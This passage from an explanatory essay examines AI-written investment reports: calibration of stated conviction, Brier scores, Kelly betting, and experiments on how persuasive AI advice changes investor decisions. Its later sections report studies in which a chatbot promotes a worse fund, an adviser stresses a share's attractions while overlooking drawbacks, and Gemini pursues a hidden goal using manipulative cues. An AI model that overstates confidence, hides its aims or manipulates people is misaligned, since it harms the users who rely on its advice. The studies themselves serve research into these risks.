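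In practice, the measure is noisy and hard to standardise, as the organisers of the wider workshop acknowledge in the preface to its proceedings (FinNLP, 2025). The more basic difficulty is that it combines the quality of the calls with the way readers respond to them. Suppose that readers always choose to buy or sell, and that 58 out of 100 decisions are correct. At least two very different systems could produce that score:

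- The system makes 66 right calls out of 100. Readers follow three quarters of its calls, right or wrong, and do the opposite on the rest.
- The system makes only 50 right calls. Readers follow 45 of them, but they also reject 13 of the 50 wrong ones.

Both systems would score 58% in the contest before any instruction to persuade. If the instruction led readers to follow every call, the first system's score would rise to 66% and the second's would fall to 50%, so the instruction would help the first system's readers and harm the second's.

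The organisers could distinguish these cases by scoring each report's recommendations against share prices and then counting how often readers followed the right ones and the wrong ones. The first step needs no readers, so it could easily cover thousands of earnings calls. The second would show whether FinDebate's readers did well because its recommendations were good or because they could tell which ones to ignore.

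## What a stated conviction level claims, and how to check it

Scoring a report's recommendations against share prices would also show whether its conviction levels match how often the recommendations turn out to be right. Cai and colleagues describe FinDebate's confidence levels as calibrated, but they don't report how often the calls it made with 75% confidence came true.

It seems fair to read FinDebate's 75% conviction figure as the probability that the call is right, because the prompt that sets it also asks for "realistic probability assessments for outcomes". But the prompts never define conviction, so a reader could take it as a measure of enthusiasm.

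One wrong call doesn't refute a stated conviction of 75%, because a calibrated system still gets a quarter of such calls wrong. A fair check needs many calls, each with its horizon and probability recorded before the price moves. It also needs a definition of success. For example, readers can't check 75% conviction in a Neutral call unless the report defines how large a move still counts as neutral.

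### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

To measure calibration, researchers sort calls into groups with similar stated probabilities. Suppose group k contains nₖ of the N calls, the average probability stated in it is pₖ, and the share of its calls that came true is aₖ. Then

calibration error = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × |aₖ − pₖ|,

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. If a system states 75% for every call and 58% come true, there is only one group, and the calibration error is 0.17, or 17 percentage points.

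A system can have no calibration error and still be of little use. If 58% of its calls come true and it states 58% for all of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a reader choose between them. Resolution measures how well the stated probabilities separate the better calls from the worse ones:

resolution = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × (aₖ − a)²,

where a is the share of all calls that came true. With a single group, resolution is zero.

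The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes both properties into account. Let y be 1 if a call came true and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of (p − y)² over all calls, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If every call in a group has the same stated probability, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × (pₖ − aₖ)² − resolution + a(1 − a).

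The first part penalises poor calibration, the second rewards resolution, and the third depends only on the overall hit rate.

The table shows the scores of three systems whose calls are right 58% of the time. They differ only in the probability they state for every call.

| Stated probability | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.58 × 0.25² + 0.42 × 0.75² | 0.2725 |
| 50% | 0.58 × 0.50² + 0.42 × 0.50² | 0.2500 |
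| 58% | 0.58 × 0.42² + 0.42 × 0.58² | 0.2436 |

The system that states 75% scores worse than the one that always says 50%, even though its calls are better than a coin flip.

The 58% in FinDebate's contest result is the accuracy of the readers' decisions. Nobody has published how often the reports' own calls were right, and that figure could be higher. It could even be 75%, if readers followed only 66% of the right calls and 66% of the wrong ones, and did the opposite on the rest, though that seems unlikely for reports they rated highly persuasive.

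If the hit rate was about 58%, the contest's 64 calls would be enough to cast serious doubt on the 75% figure, but too few to rule out a coin flip. The standard error for a true rate of 75% is about 5.4 points, so 58% would be about three standard errors too low.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Suppose a call has a true probability q of being right and the report states p. The expected Brier score is

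q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part doesn't depend on p. The second is smallest when p equals q, so the writer does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking scores reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose a contest measured the average distance between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring it. For a call with a 58% chance of being right, stating 58% would give an expected error of about 0.49, while stating 100% would give 0.42.

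A persuasion target doesn't depend on whether the call turns out to be right. If readers are more likely to follow a call stated at 80% than one stated at 60%, a writer trying to persuade them should state 80%, whether the true probability is 55% or 85%.

### The same conviction for strong and weak calls

FinDebate's weekly and monthly calls all have a stated conviction of 75%, so readers can't use the figure to see which calls rest on strong evidence, even if exactly 75% of them turn out to be right. Next-day calls can range from 70% to 80%, but if the model used that range accurately, its best and worst calls would differ by only ten points.

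Two perfectly calibrated systems can each be right on 58 of 100 calls while stating different conviction levels. One states 58% for every call, and the other states 66% for 50 calls and 50% for the rest. The second has a better Brier score, 0.2372 against 0.2436, because it has some resolution. Its readers can also act on the 66% calls, which have a real advantage, and ignore the others.

### What overconfidence does to an investor's stake

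Probabilities matter to investors mainly because they affect how much to stake. In *FinBench*, Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026) describe a system that is right 55% of the time but states 99% confidence. They write that an investor who uses that stated confidence in standard bet-sizing rules will eventually lose their capital.

John Kelly published the best-known of these rules in 1956. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make an even-money bet, where a win pays as much as a loss costs. The first loss ruins an investor who stakes everything each time, while one who stakes only 1% of their money each time barely profits from a good record. Kelly's rule gives the stake between these extremes that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

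If the investor stakes a fraction f of their wealth, a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because these multiplications build on each other, the quantity to maximise is the average logarithm of the change:

growth per bet = q × ln(1 + f) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − f),

where q is the probability of winning. Growth is highest where q ÷ (1 + f) = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − f), which gives f = 2q − 1. At 50% the investor should stake nothing, and at 100% everything.

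An investor who believes a stated 75% will stake half their wealth on each call. If the calls are right only 58% of the time, the growth per bet is

0.58 × ln(1.5) + 0.42 × ln(0.5) ≈ −0.056.

An investor who believes 58% will stake 16%, and the growth is

0.58 × ln(1.16) + 0.42 × ln(0.84) ≈ +0.013.

If both start with $10,000 and win 58 of 100 bets, the first ends with about $37 and the second with about $36,000. They followed the same calls, so the difference comes from the first believing the wrong probability.

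Resolution is worth money too. If the second investor knew which half of the calls had a 66% chance and which had 50%, they could stake 32% on the better half and nothing on the rest. Their growth would double, to about 0.026 per call, even though the calls would be no better.

The first investor's result depends on following the rule in full. With a hit rate of 58%, any stake above about 31% of wealth shrinks it in the long run, and Kelly's formula gives that stake at a stated probability of about 66%. Cautious bettors often stake half of what the formula gives. At a stated probability of 75%, they would stake a quarter of their wealth, and their growth would be slightly positive, at about 0.009 per bet.

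Share trades also aren't even-money bets. A share that disappoints over a month usually loses a small part of its value, so an investor who puts half their wealth into it without borrowing will usually lose far less than half. Few private investors use Kelly's formula, though many presumably buy more when a report sounds surer. The calculation gives good reason to expect losses, but in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading systems built on language models, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that nobody has yet tested whether poor calibration loses money through the size of positions.

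### How well models judge their own forecasts

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Kalshi settled the questions after 1 October 2025, by which time the training data of all five models had ended. Most of the questions were about sport, politics or entertainment, and only eight were in the financial category. Nel told the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

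| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap (points) | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident. Their accuracy varied by only five points, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was more than three times as large for Qwen3 as for Claude.

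Nel draws two stronger conclusions that are less secure. He reports that GPT-5.2, which reasoned at length before answering, had by far the worst calibration error, and that only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster who always stated the base rate of 40%. But the prompt asked for the probability of "yes", even when the model answered "no". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a figure below 50% only once, so it seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer instead.

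If so, the scoring treated a confident and correct "no" as a confident and wrong "yes". Claude mostly used the intended format, answering "no" on 191 questions and giving figures below 50% on 177. The comparison may therefore partly measure how the models read the question. The figures in the table avoid this problem because they compare each model's confidence in its own answer with whether that answer was right.

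FinBench applies similar ideas to share prices. At 9:30, 12:30 and 15:30 New York time, a model receives only the prices and news available at that moment. It then states the probability that a share will be higher at 15:55 and gives a range that should contain the return 80% of the time. Ghosh and Devarakonda score the probability with the Brier score and the range with the Winkler score, which is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the return falls outside it. A higher Winkler score is worse, so very wide ranges are penalised as well as narrow ones that miss. If the range runs from −1% to +2% and the share gains 4%, the score is 3 + 10 × 2 = 23.

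Ghosh and Devarakonda have so far published only a small pilot, with 33 forecasts for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia on 15 January 2025. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. In the morning forecasts, four of the six were right about all three shares, with Brier scores from 0.106 to 0.143. The other two were wrong about Microsoft, having given it a 55% and a 56% chance of rising. Forecasts for three large technology companies on one day can't show which model is better calibrated, and Ghosh and Devarakonda present the pilot as a check that the scoring works.

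### AI forecasters draw level with professionals

AI systems look more capable in recent forecasting contests. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters state probabilities for the same events. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by an average of 20 points per question. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions, too small to distinguish from chance.

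*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points that summer. People still do somewhat better in the individual rankings, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

A second benchmark gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of ForecastBench's questions use data from Yahoo! Finance. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

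The leading forecasting systems are usually more complex than a chatbot. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring tournament, searched several news and research services and combined the forecasts from multiple runs. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

These contests score the overall quality of the probabilities, so matching professionals doesn't by itself prove good calibration. It does make very poor calibration unlikely, because a system that often stated 95% and was wrong would score badly. The results also don't mean that AI can pick shares with 75% accuracy. Share prices already reflect much of what investors know, and on many earnings calls even the best forecaster might be justified in stating only 53%.

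### Ability or instructions

Poor calibration in an AI-written report could come from the model or from its instructions. FinDebate's prompt sets the conviction level, so even a model with perfect judgement would have to state about 75%.

Experiments on some of the same models suggest that they would often have chosen lower figures. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. Each model also stated the probability that its guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers worked out the real probability from official US life tables. They tested versions of four of the five models on which Cai and colleagues ran FinDebate:

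| Model | Average stated probability | Average real probability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 53.8% |

On a task with an average success rate near 54%, none of the models stated an average probability close to 75%, and the largest gap was about ten points. In the FinBench pilot, GPT-4o got all three of its morning forecasts right, and its score of 0.106 corresponds to a stated probability of about 67%, which is below FinDebate's band. Share prices don't follow stable patterns as life expectancy does, so the models might do worse on monthly calls. Still, they can evidently state moderate probabilities when the prompt allows it.

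Removing the band wouldn't fix all the miscalibration. Across all their tests, Michael and colleagues found that models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. The models also adjusted their confidence too little for difficulty. When a guess about age at death had to be within one year, they stated a 34% chance of being right on average, but the real probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 81% and the real probability was 92%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. If it holds for shares, models will be most overconfident about short-term price moves, which are among the hardest things to predict.

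Some of this comes from training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. This training raised the average calibration error on multiple-choice questions from about 6 to 19 percentage points, and the chat format added nearly three more. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as a user's. The average difference was between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

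A model's stated confidence may reflect how firmly it will commit to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated in words with the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers. The part of stated confidence not shared with those probabilities was still related to how firmly the model later committed to its answer, but had almost no relationship to whether the answer was right. FinDebate's prompts include repeated demands for conviction, which might raise the stated figure even without a fixed band.

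Metaculus's own prompt, by contrast, gives the model a news summary and asks for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no" and another that leads to "yes". The model then states a probability anywhere from 0 to 100%. This lets the model report weak evidence as weak, but it doesn't guarantee calibration, just as KalshiBench's explicit instruction didn't.

The direct test would give one model the same earnings calls under both kinds of prompt and score its probabilities against later prices. No such comparison seems to exist for investment reports. Evidence from other tasks suggests that letting the model state any probability would reduce FinDebate's overconfidence but not remove it.

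### Confidence without a number

Readers also infer confidence from the wording. For example, a report on ABM might include the sentence "The raised guidance suggests that demand may hold up" or "The raised guidance clearly shows that demand will hold up." Neither gives a probability, but a reader will probably infer a higher one from the second.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment designed to isolate this effect. The researchers randomly gave each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not it contained an error. They changed only marker words, such as "might" and "perhaps" for hedged and "definitely" and "obvious" for confident. They chose these markers because earlier research had found that hedged wording lowers readers' trust and confident wording raises it, even when the answer is wrong.

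*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured how confident people felt about decisions they had made with AI advice. Participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.14 points. Both effects are small, and neither concerns tone alone.

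*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. Readers might therefore find a report that gives 75% more credible than one that gives 99%, in which case FinDebate's moderate-looking figure would make its reports more persuasive.

The preservation constraint fixes the printed number but not the tone. The Leader can keep "75%" and replace "suggests" with "clearly shows" throughout. If this leads a reader to believe 85%, they would stake 70% of their wealth under Kelly's rule, and with a hit rate of 58% their growth would fall from −0.056 to about −0.20 per bet. Checking the printed figures would not reveal the change. Researchers could detect it by asking readers after each report how likely they think the call is to be right, then calculating the Brier score of their answers.

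## How promotional reports change amateurs' and professionals' decisions

Cai and colleagues' results can't isolate the effect of FinDebate's instruction to persuade. Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Can GPT-4 Sway Experts' Investment Decisions?* They had GPT-4 write reports on earnings calls as either a financial analyst or a stock promoter, and recorded how often investors changed their decisions after reading them.

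### An analyst's prompt and a promoter's prompt

The researchers chose the recommendation before GPT-4 wrote anything, much as FinDebate's last stage receives calls that have already been made. In the analyst prompt, they asked for "a detailed summary report" with a buy or sell stance and a focus on key financial metrics. In the promoter prompt for a buy report, they asked for "a compelling promotion on the company". Programs that score the tone of financial text rated the promoter's buy reports more positive than the analyst's.

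The promoter's sell prompt was milder than the buy prompt. It specified "a cautious or skeptical perspective" rather than a compelling report, so the buy reports better test an instruction to persuade. Even for buy reports, the promoter's and analyst's prompts differ in more than persuasion, because only the analyst's mentions financial metrics.

The 13 participants came from a university. The eight amateurs were students with a background in finance but no work experience. The five professionals were part-time doctoral students who had worked in finance for more than five years, three of them for more than ten. All 13 got full marks in a financial literacy test, so even the amateurs probably knew more than most retail investors.

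Participants first read a neutral summary of an earnings call, written by a Reuters journalist or by GPT-4, and predicted whether the share would rise or fall over three trading days. They then read a document that argued for buying or selling the same share, and predicted again. The second document was a professional analyst's report, a GPT-4 report written with the analyst prompt, or a GPT-4 report written with the promoter prompt. The researchers removed the companies' names so that participants couldn't use what they already knew about them.

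Participants earned 3,000 yen (about $20) an hour if most of their decisions were correct, and 2,000 yen otherwise. *Beyond Turing Test*, an earlier draft of the paper, puts the threshold at 50%. The higher rate gave participants a reason to be careful, but they earned no more for getting 70% right than for getting 55% right.

The researchers had matching analyst reports for 234 earnings calls, but testing them all would have cost about $4,000, so they trained a small model to predict share prices from the texts and kept 75 cases in which the second document changed its prediction. Documents that change a model's prediction may also be unusually good at changing people's decisions, so the effects are probably larger than they would be in a random sample.

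### How often readers changed their minds

The table gives the share of decisions that changed after the second document.

| Second document | Amateurs | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 buy report, analyst prompt | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4 buy report, promoter prompt | 18.9% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4 sell report, analyst prompt | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 sell report, promoter prompt | 42.9% | 36.4% |
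| Human analyst's report, buy or sell | 25.0% | 28.3% |

The professionals changed their decisions more than twice as often after the promoter's reports as after the analyst-style ones, for both buy and sell reports. Takayanagi and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to estimate the effect of each document feature while holding the others constant. The promoter prompt roughly tripled the professionals' odds of changing a decision (p = 0.037, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise less than 4% of the time if the prompt had no effect). It had almost no overall effect on the amateurs (p = 0.975), who changed their decisions more often after promotional buy reports but less often after promotional sell reports.

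Amateurs already changed half of their decisions after a plain sell report, which left fewer for promotion to change, so this result doesn't mean that they resist persuasion. Their odds of changing a decision were about four times as high after a sell report as after a buy report, and 76% of their changes were towards predicting a fall, compared with 58% for the professionals.

The paper doesn't give the counts behind these percentages, but 31.8% and 13.6% match seven and three decisions out of only 22. A gap of that size between two sets of 22 decisions would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The regression gets a clearer result by combining buy and sell reports, but it seems to treat every decision as independent, even though the same five professionals made them all. Comparing the estimates for professionals and amateurs directly gives a p-value of about 0.08. There is therefore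 suggestive evidence that promotion influenced the professionals, and weaker evidence that it influenced them more than the amateurs.

Participants also rated how convincing each document was, from 1 to 5. The professionals gave the promoter's reports 2.95, the analyst-style GPT-4 reports 2.80 and the human analysts' reports 3.48. The difference between the two kinds of GPT-4 report could easily be due to chance. But the promoter's reports changed the professionals' decisions at least as often as the human analysts' reports did. A developer who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the promoter prompt barely worked. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found a similar pattern in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, in which 240 people ranked shares with an AI adviser. Tailoring the adviser's arguments changed people's rankings without improving their opinion of the adviser.

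The amateurs preferred GPT-4's reports, rating them above 4 for convincingness and the human analysts' reports 3.22. Their written reasons suggest this was because they looked for simple signs, such as a rise in earnings per share since the previous quarter, which GPT-4 emphasised. Professionals looked instead for surprises, such as results that beat the market's expectations, which the human analysts tended to highlight.

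The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, and a newer model might do better with professionals. But in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, professional analysts' reports still scored higher for depth and coherence than those of AI research agents.

### Persuasive arguments from human analysts

A larger experiment gives more reason to doubt that amateurs ignore promotion. In *The Influence of Persuasion on Investor Decision-Making*, Broietti and Rover (2024) asked 576 accounting, business and economics undergraduates in southern Brazil to choose between two companies. The students saw each company's share price, profit and equity, along with an excerpt from a financial analyst's report. Only some excerpts contained persuasive arguments that drew on the analyst's authority.

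Each student saw one of six scenarios, with 96 students in each. When both companies had made losses and only one had a persuasive report, 60 students chose the company with that report. When both had made gains, 59 did. That is about 62% in each scenario, compared with 50% for an even split.

In another scenario, one company had a gain and a plain report, while the other had a loss and a persuasive report. Again 59 of the 96 students chose the company with the persuasive report, leaving 39% who chose the company with the gain. That share had been between 76% and 84% when the two reports were equally persuasive or equally plain.

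That last result is uncertain because a later table in the same paper, which tracks how students changed their choices, implies that only 50 of the 96 first chose the losing company, not 59. If 50 is correct, the students had no clear preference, although the arguments would still have cancelled most of the winning company's advantage.

The experiment also can't show that persuasion led anyone into a bad investment, because Broietti and Rover didn't compare the choices with later returns. A share that has just fallen may be a good purchase at its new price. Takayanagi and colleagues measured both influence and whether the decisions were correct.

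### What the changes did to accuracy

After the neutral summaries, the amateurs' predictions were right 61.2% of the time and the professionals' 61.3%. After the second document, these figures fell to 45.8% and 44.7%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

These figures also show roughly how many changes were mistakes. Each decision had only two options, so a change either turned a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. Call the shares of all decisions that changed in these ways h (harmful) and g (good). About 29% of the amateurs' decisions changed, and their accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points, so

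h + g = 0.29 and h − g = 0.154.

Adding the two equations gives 2h = 0.444, so h is about 0.22 and g about 0.07. In 100 decisions, the amateurs abandoned about 22 correct answers and corrected about seven wrong ones, so roughly three in four of their changes were mistakes.

The 29% is an estimate, because the amateurs changed 31.3% of their decisions after GPT-4's reports and 25.0% after the human analysts', and the paper doesn't give the exact mix of the two kinds of report. Anywhere in that range, between 75% and 81% of the amateurs' changes were harmful, compared with about 80% of the professionals'.

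The amateurs' accuracy fell more than twice as much as would be expected from worthless advice. If they had changed 29% of their answers at random, 61% of those answers would have been right to begin with, and accuracy would have fallen by about 6.5 points.

Luck may explain why the changes were harmful more often than random changes would be. At least two amateurs judged each case, but they were predicting the same share price, so the sample size is closer to the 75 cases than to the number of decisions. With one reader per case, there would be about 22 changes, 17 of them harmful. If good and harmful changes were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1 time in 60. If 61% of changes were harmful, as with random changes, 17 or more harmful ones would occur about 9% of the time. So the fall in accuracy is probably real, but the data can't establish that the reports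 were worse than random advice.

The fall can't be attributed to the promoter prompt either. The 45.8% combines decisions made after human analysts' reports, analyst-style GPT-4 reports and promotional ones, and the paper doesn't give accuracy for each type, so the human analysts' reports may have lowered accuracy as much as the promotional ones did. The study also had no group that read a second neutral summary, so some readers might have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked again.

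The mix of shares could also have affected accuracy. Amateurs mostly changed their predictions towards a fall. If most of the 75 shares happened to rise, those changes would have lowered accuracy even if the arguments for selling were reasonable.

### When following a report helps

A simple model shows when a more persuasive report would help its readers. Suppose a fraction f of readers follow the report's call, whatever they thought before, and the rest rely on their own judgement. If the call is right with probability p and the reader's own judgement is right with probability q, decision accuracy is

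A = fp + (1 − f)q = q + f(p − q).

In the earlier formula for FinDebate, readers who rejected a call did the opposite, so persuasion helped whenever the calls were right more than half the time. Here they use their own view instead, which is probably more realistic. Each additional reader who follows the report goes from an accuracy of q to one of p, so more persuasion helps only if p is greater than q.

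Take a reader who is right 61% of the time, like the participants after a neutral summary, and suppose that a persuasion instruction raises f from 30% to 60%. The result depends on the quality of the calls:

| Calls right | Accuracy when f = 30% | Accuracy when f = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.61 = 63.7% | 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.61 = 66.4% |
| 50% | 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.61 = 57.7% | 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.61 = 54.4% |

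Calls that are right 58% of the time would make this reader slightly worse off, even though they beat a coin flip. The same calls would help a beginner who is right only half the time. An instruction to persuade can therefore help some readers of a report and harm others. The contest results don't give either p or q for FinDebate.

The model doesn't fit the experiment with GPT-4 very well. Readers who already agree with a report have nothing to change, so if the amateurs initially disagreed with about half of the documents, changing 29% of their decisions means following about 58% of the calls they disagreed with. For their accuracy to fall to 45.8%, those calls would need to have been right only about a third of the time. That is possible in a small sample, but the readers may also have followed wrong calls more often than right ones, which the model can't represent because it uses a single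 f for both.

The model also leaves out the size of gains and losses and the option of not trading. A persuasive report on a doubtful call might do most of its harm by drawing in people who would otherwise not have traded.

### Follow rates for right and wrong advice

A much larger experiment allows separate estimates of f. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) had a final sample of 3,700 participants, some of whom acted as investors and chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. The funds had different fees, and for any given amount invested, one always paid more than the other, whatever the market did. This removes the luck involved in predicting share prices.

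Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Others first talked to either a chatbot or a person. The researchers had told the chatbot, which was based on GPT-5 mini, to promote either the better or the worse fund, and the person earned a commission for promoting one of them. In the model, p is 1 for advice to choose the better fund and 0 for advice to choose the worse one, so f can be calculated for each.

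| Adviser | Fund promoted | Chose the better fund | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Better | 87.2% | 65% |
| Chatbot | Worse | 34.4% | 46% |
| Person without financial training | Better | 80.1% | 45% |
| Person without financial training | Worse | 48.8% | 23% |

Investors followed good advice more often than bad, so the simple model is too pessimistic in implying that advice must be right more than 63.7% of the time to help them. With separate follow rates for good and bad advice, a chatbot that promoted the better fund about 56% of the time would leave investors no worse off than having no advice.

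The break-even point for the human advisers is about 48%. The chatbot has to be right more often because people follow its bad advice more. If the chatbot and the human advisers each picked funds by tossing a coin, the chatbot would reduce correct choices from 63.7% to about 61%, while the human advisers would leave them roughly unchanged.

These investors could compare the fees themselves, and the arithmetic supported a chatbot that promoted the better fund. Readers of an investment report can't look up next month's share price, so they may find it harder to tell good calls from bad ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that when people answered reasoning questions without feedback, an AI adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

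The experiment is weaker evidence about financial skill than it appears. According to *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a University of Bayreuth press release on the study, misleading AI advice can lead even financially capable people astray. Of the participants who invested larger amounts, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse one. Of those who invested smaller amounts, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice.

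But most people in both groups had chosen the same fund, the one with the lower management fee, which was the right choice only for larger investments. Many of the larger investors may therefore have been correct because a common rule of thumb suited their case, though they also scored higher on financial literacy.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied persuasiveness more directly. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

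The neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often than the predictions alone did. Accuracy didn't measurably improve, even though the predictions were right about 67% to 76% of the time, because the rate at which people followed them (f in the model) rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones.

The persuasive styles didn't raise the follow rate above that of the neutral explanations, and the rate appeared to drop for the most extreme style, which included exaggerated language. That drop may be chance, but exaggeration could plausibly make readers suspicious. If so, a model told to maximise persuasion could exaggerate and persuade fewer readers than a plain explanation would.

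## Whether investors can tell good advice from persuasive advice

Readers who notice exaggeration and discount it have some protection against a persuasive report. That requires judging the advice separately from how pleasant or confident it sounds. Experiments with AI advisers suggest that investors often can't do this, although they don't follow every AI recommendation.

### A cheerful adviser and a careful one

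In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues recruited 64 people at a university to consult an adviser built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious saver who wants regular dividends. The adviser asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four shares one at a time. Afterwards, the participant ranked the shares.

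A financial expert had already scored each share by how many of the investor's three preferences it met. Good advice in this study therefore means advice that brings the participant's ranking closer to the expert's, regardless of how the shares later performed.

Half of the participants compared two versions of the adviser. One was extroverted, agreeable and not very careful, and the other was conscientious, reserved and prone to worry. Rankings made with the extroverted adviser had an average correlation of 0.12 with the expert's, compared with 0.26 for the conscientious one. Yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again, rating their intention at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.88 for the conscientious one.

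Only the difference in willingness has strong statistical support. Its p-value of 0.005 remains significant after correcting for the seven questions participants answered. Takayanagi and colleagues report no test of the difference between the correlations of 0.12 and 0.26. That difference is small. With four shares, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the gap amounts to less than one such swap per person. If participants' rankings varied about as much as random ones, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.15, slightly more than the gap.

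The paper's abstract also says that people felt more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and trusted it more emotionally. The difference in satisfaction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Emotional trust differed significantly only among participants whose preferences both advisers had mostly understood, and the averages suggest there were 17 of them. The safest conclusion is that people preferred an adviser whose advice was no better and may have been worse.

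The extroverted adviser used more positive words than the conscientious one, which used more negative words and more words expressing uncertainty. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the extroverted adviser concentrated on a share's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks. Nobody had told it to sell anything, so asking for a cheerful manner may be enough to produce selective emphasis.

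The other half of the participants provided stronger evidence that people can't recognise good advice. They compared an adviser that knew only about the shares with one that also received the preferences from the interview. When the interview had captured more than half of the participant's preferences, the correlation between the participants' rankings and the expert's was 0.48, significantly better than the 0.11 for the adviser without the preferences. When the interview had failed, the correlation was −0.23, so participants tended to rank unsuitable shares above suitable ones.

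Participants barely noticed the difference between these advisers. Across the whole group, they rated the personalised one 5.72 for understanding their needs and the other 5.76. Of the seven ratings, only the one for providing the necessary financial knowledge differed significantly. But the participants were role-playing, and someone investing their own savings might notice sooner that an adviser had misunderstood them.

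### A hidden goal and two invented funds

The extroverted adviser had no preferred outcome, but in the finance part of their experiment, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a preferred outcome and hid it from the participants. These 3,309 people, who lived in the UK, the US and India, each divided a hypothetical sum, such as £1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one, both invented for the study. For British and American participants, the stable fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose about 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more.

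About two thirds of the participants then discussed the choice with Gemini, which argued for one of the funds. The rest read six cards, three for one fund and three against the other. The comparison therefore shows how much more persuasive a one-sided conversation is than one-sided cards.

The researchers gave Gemini a goal and one of two sets of instructions. In one condition, they told it to pursue the goal with manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear. In the other, they didn't tell it to use those cues, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

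After choosing a final allocation, participants could keep a small extra bonus, such as £1, or stake it on their strategy. They believed staking it could double the bonus or lose them half of it. The researchers told them afterwards that nothing had been invested.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put much more into the fund they already favoured | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
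| Switched most of their money to the promoted fund | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| Staked some of the bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
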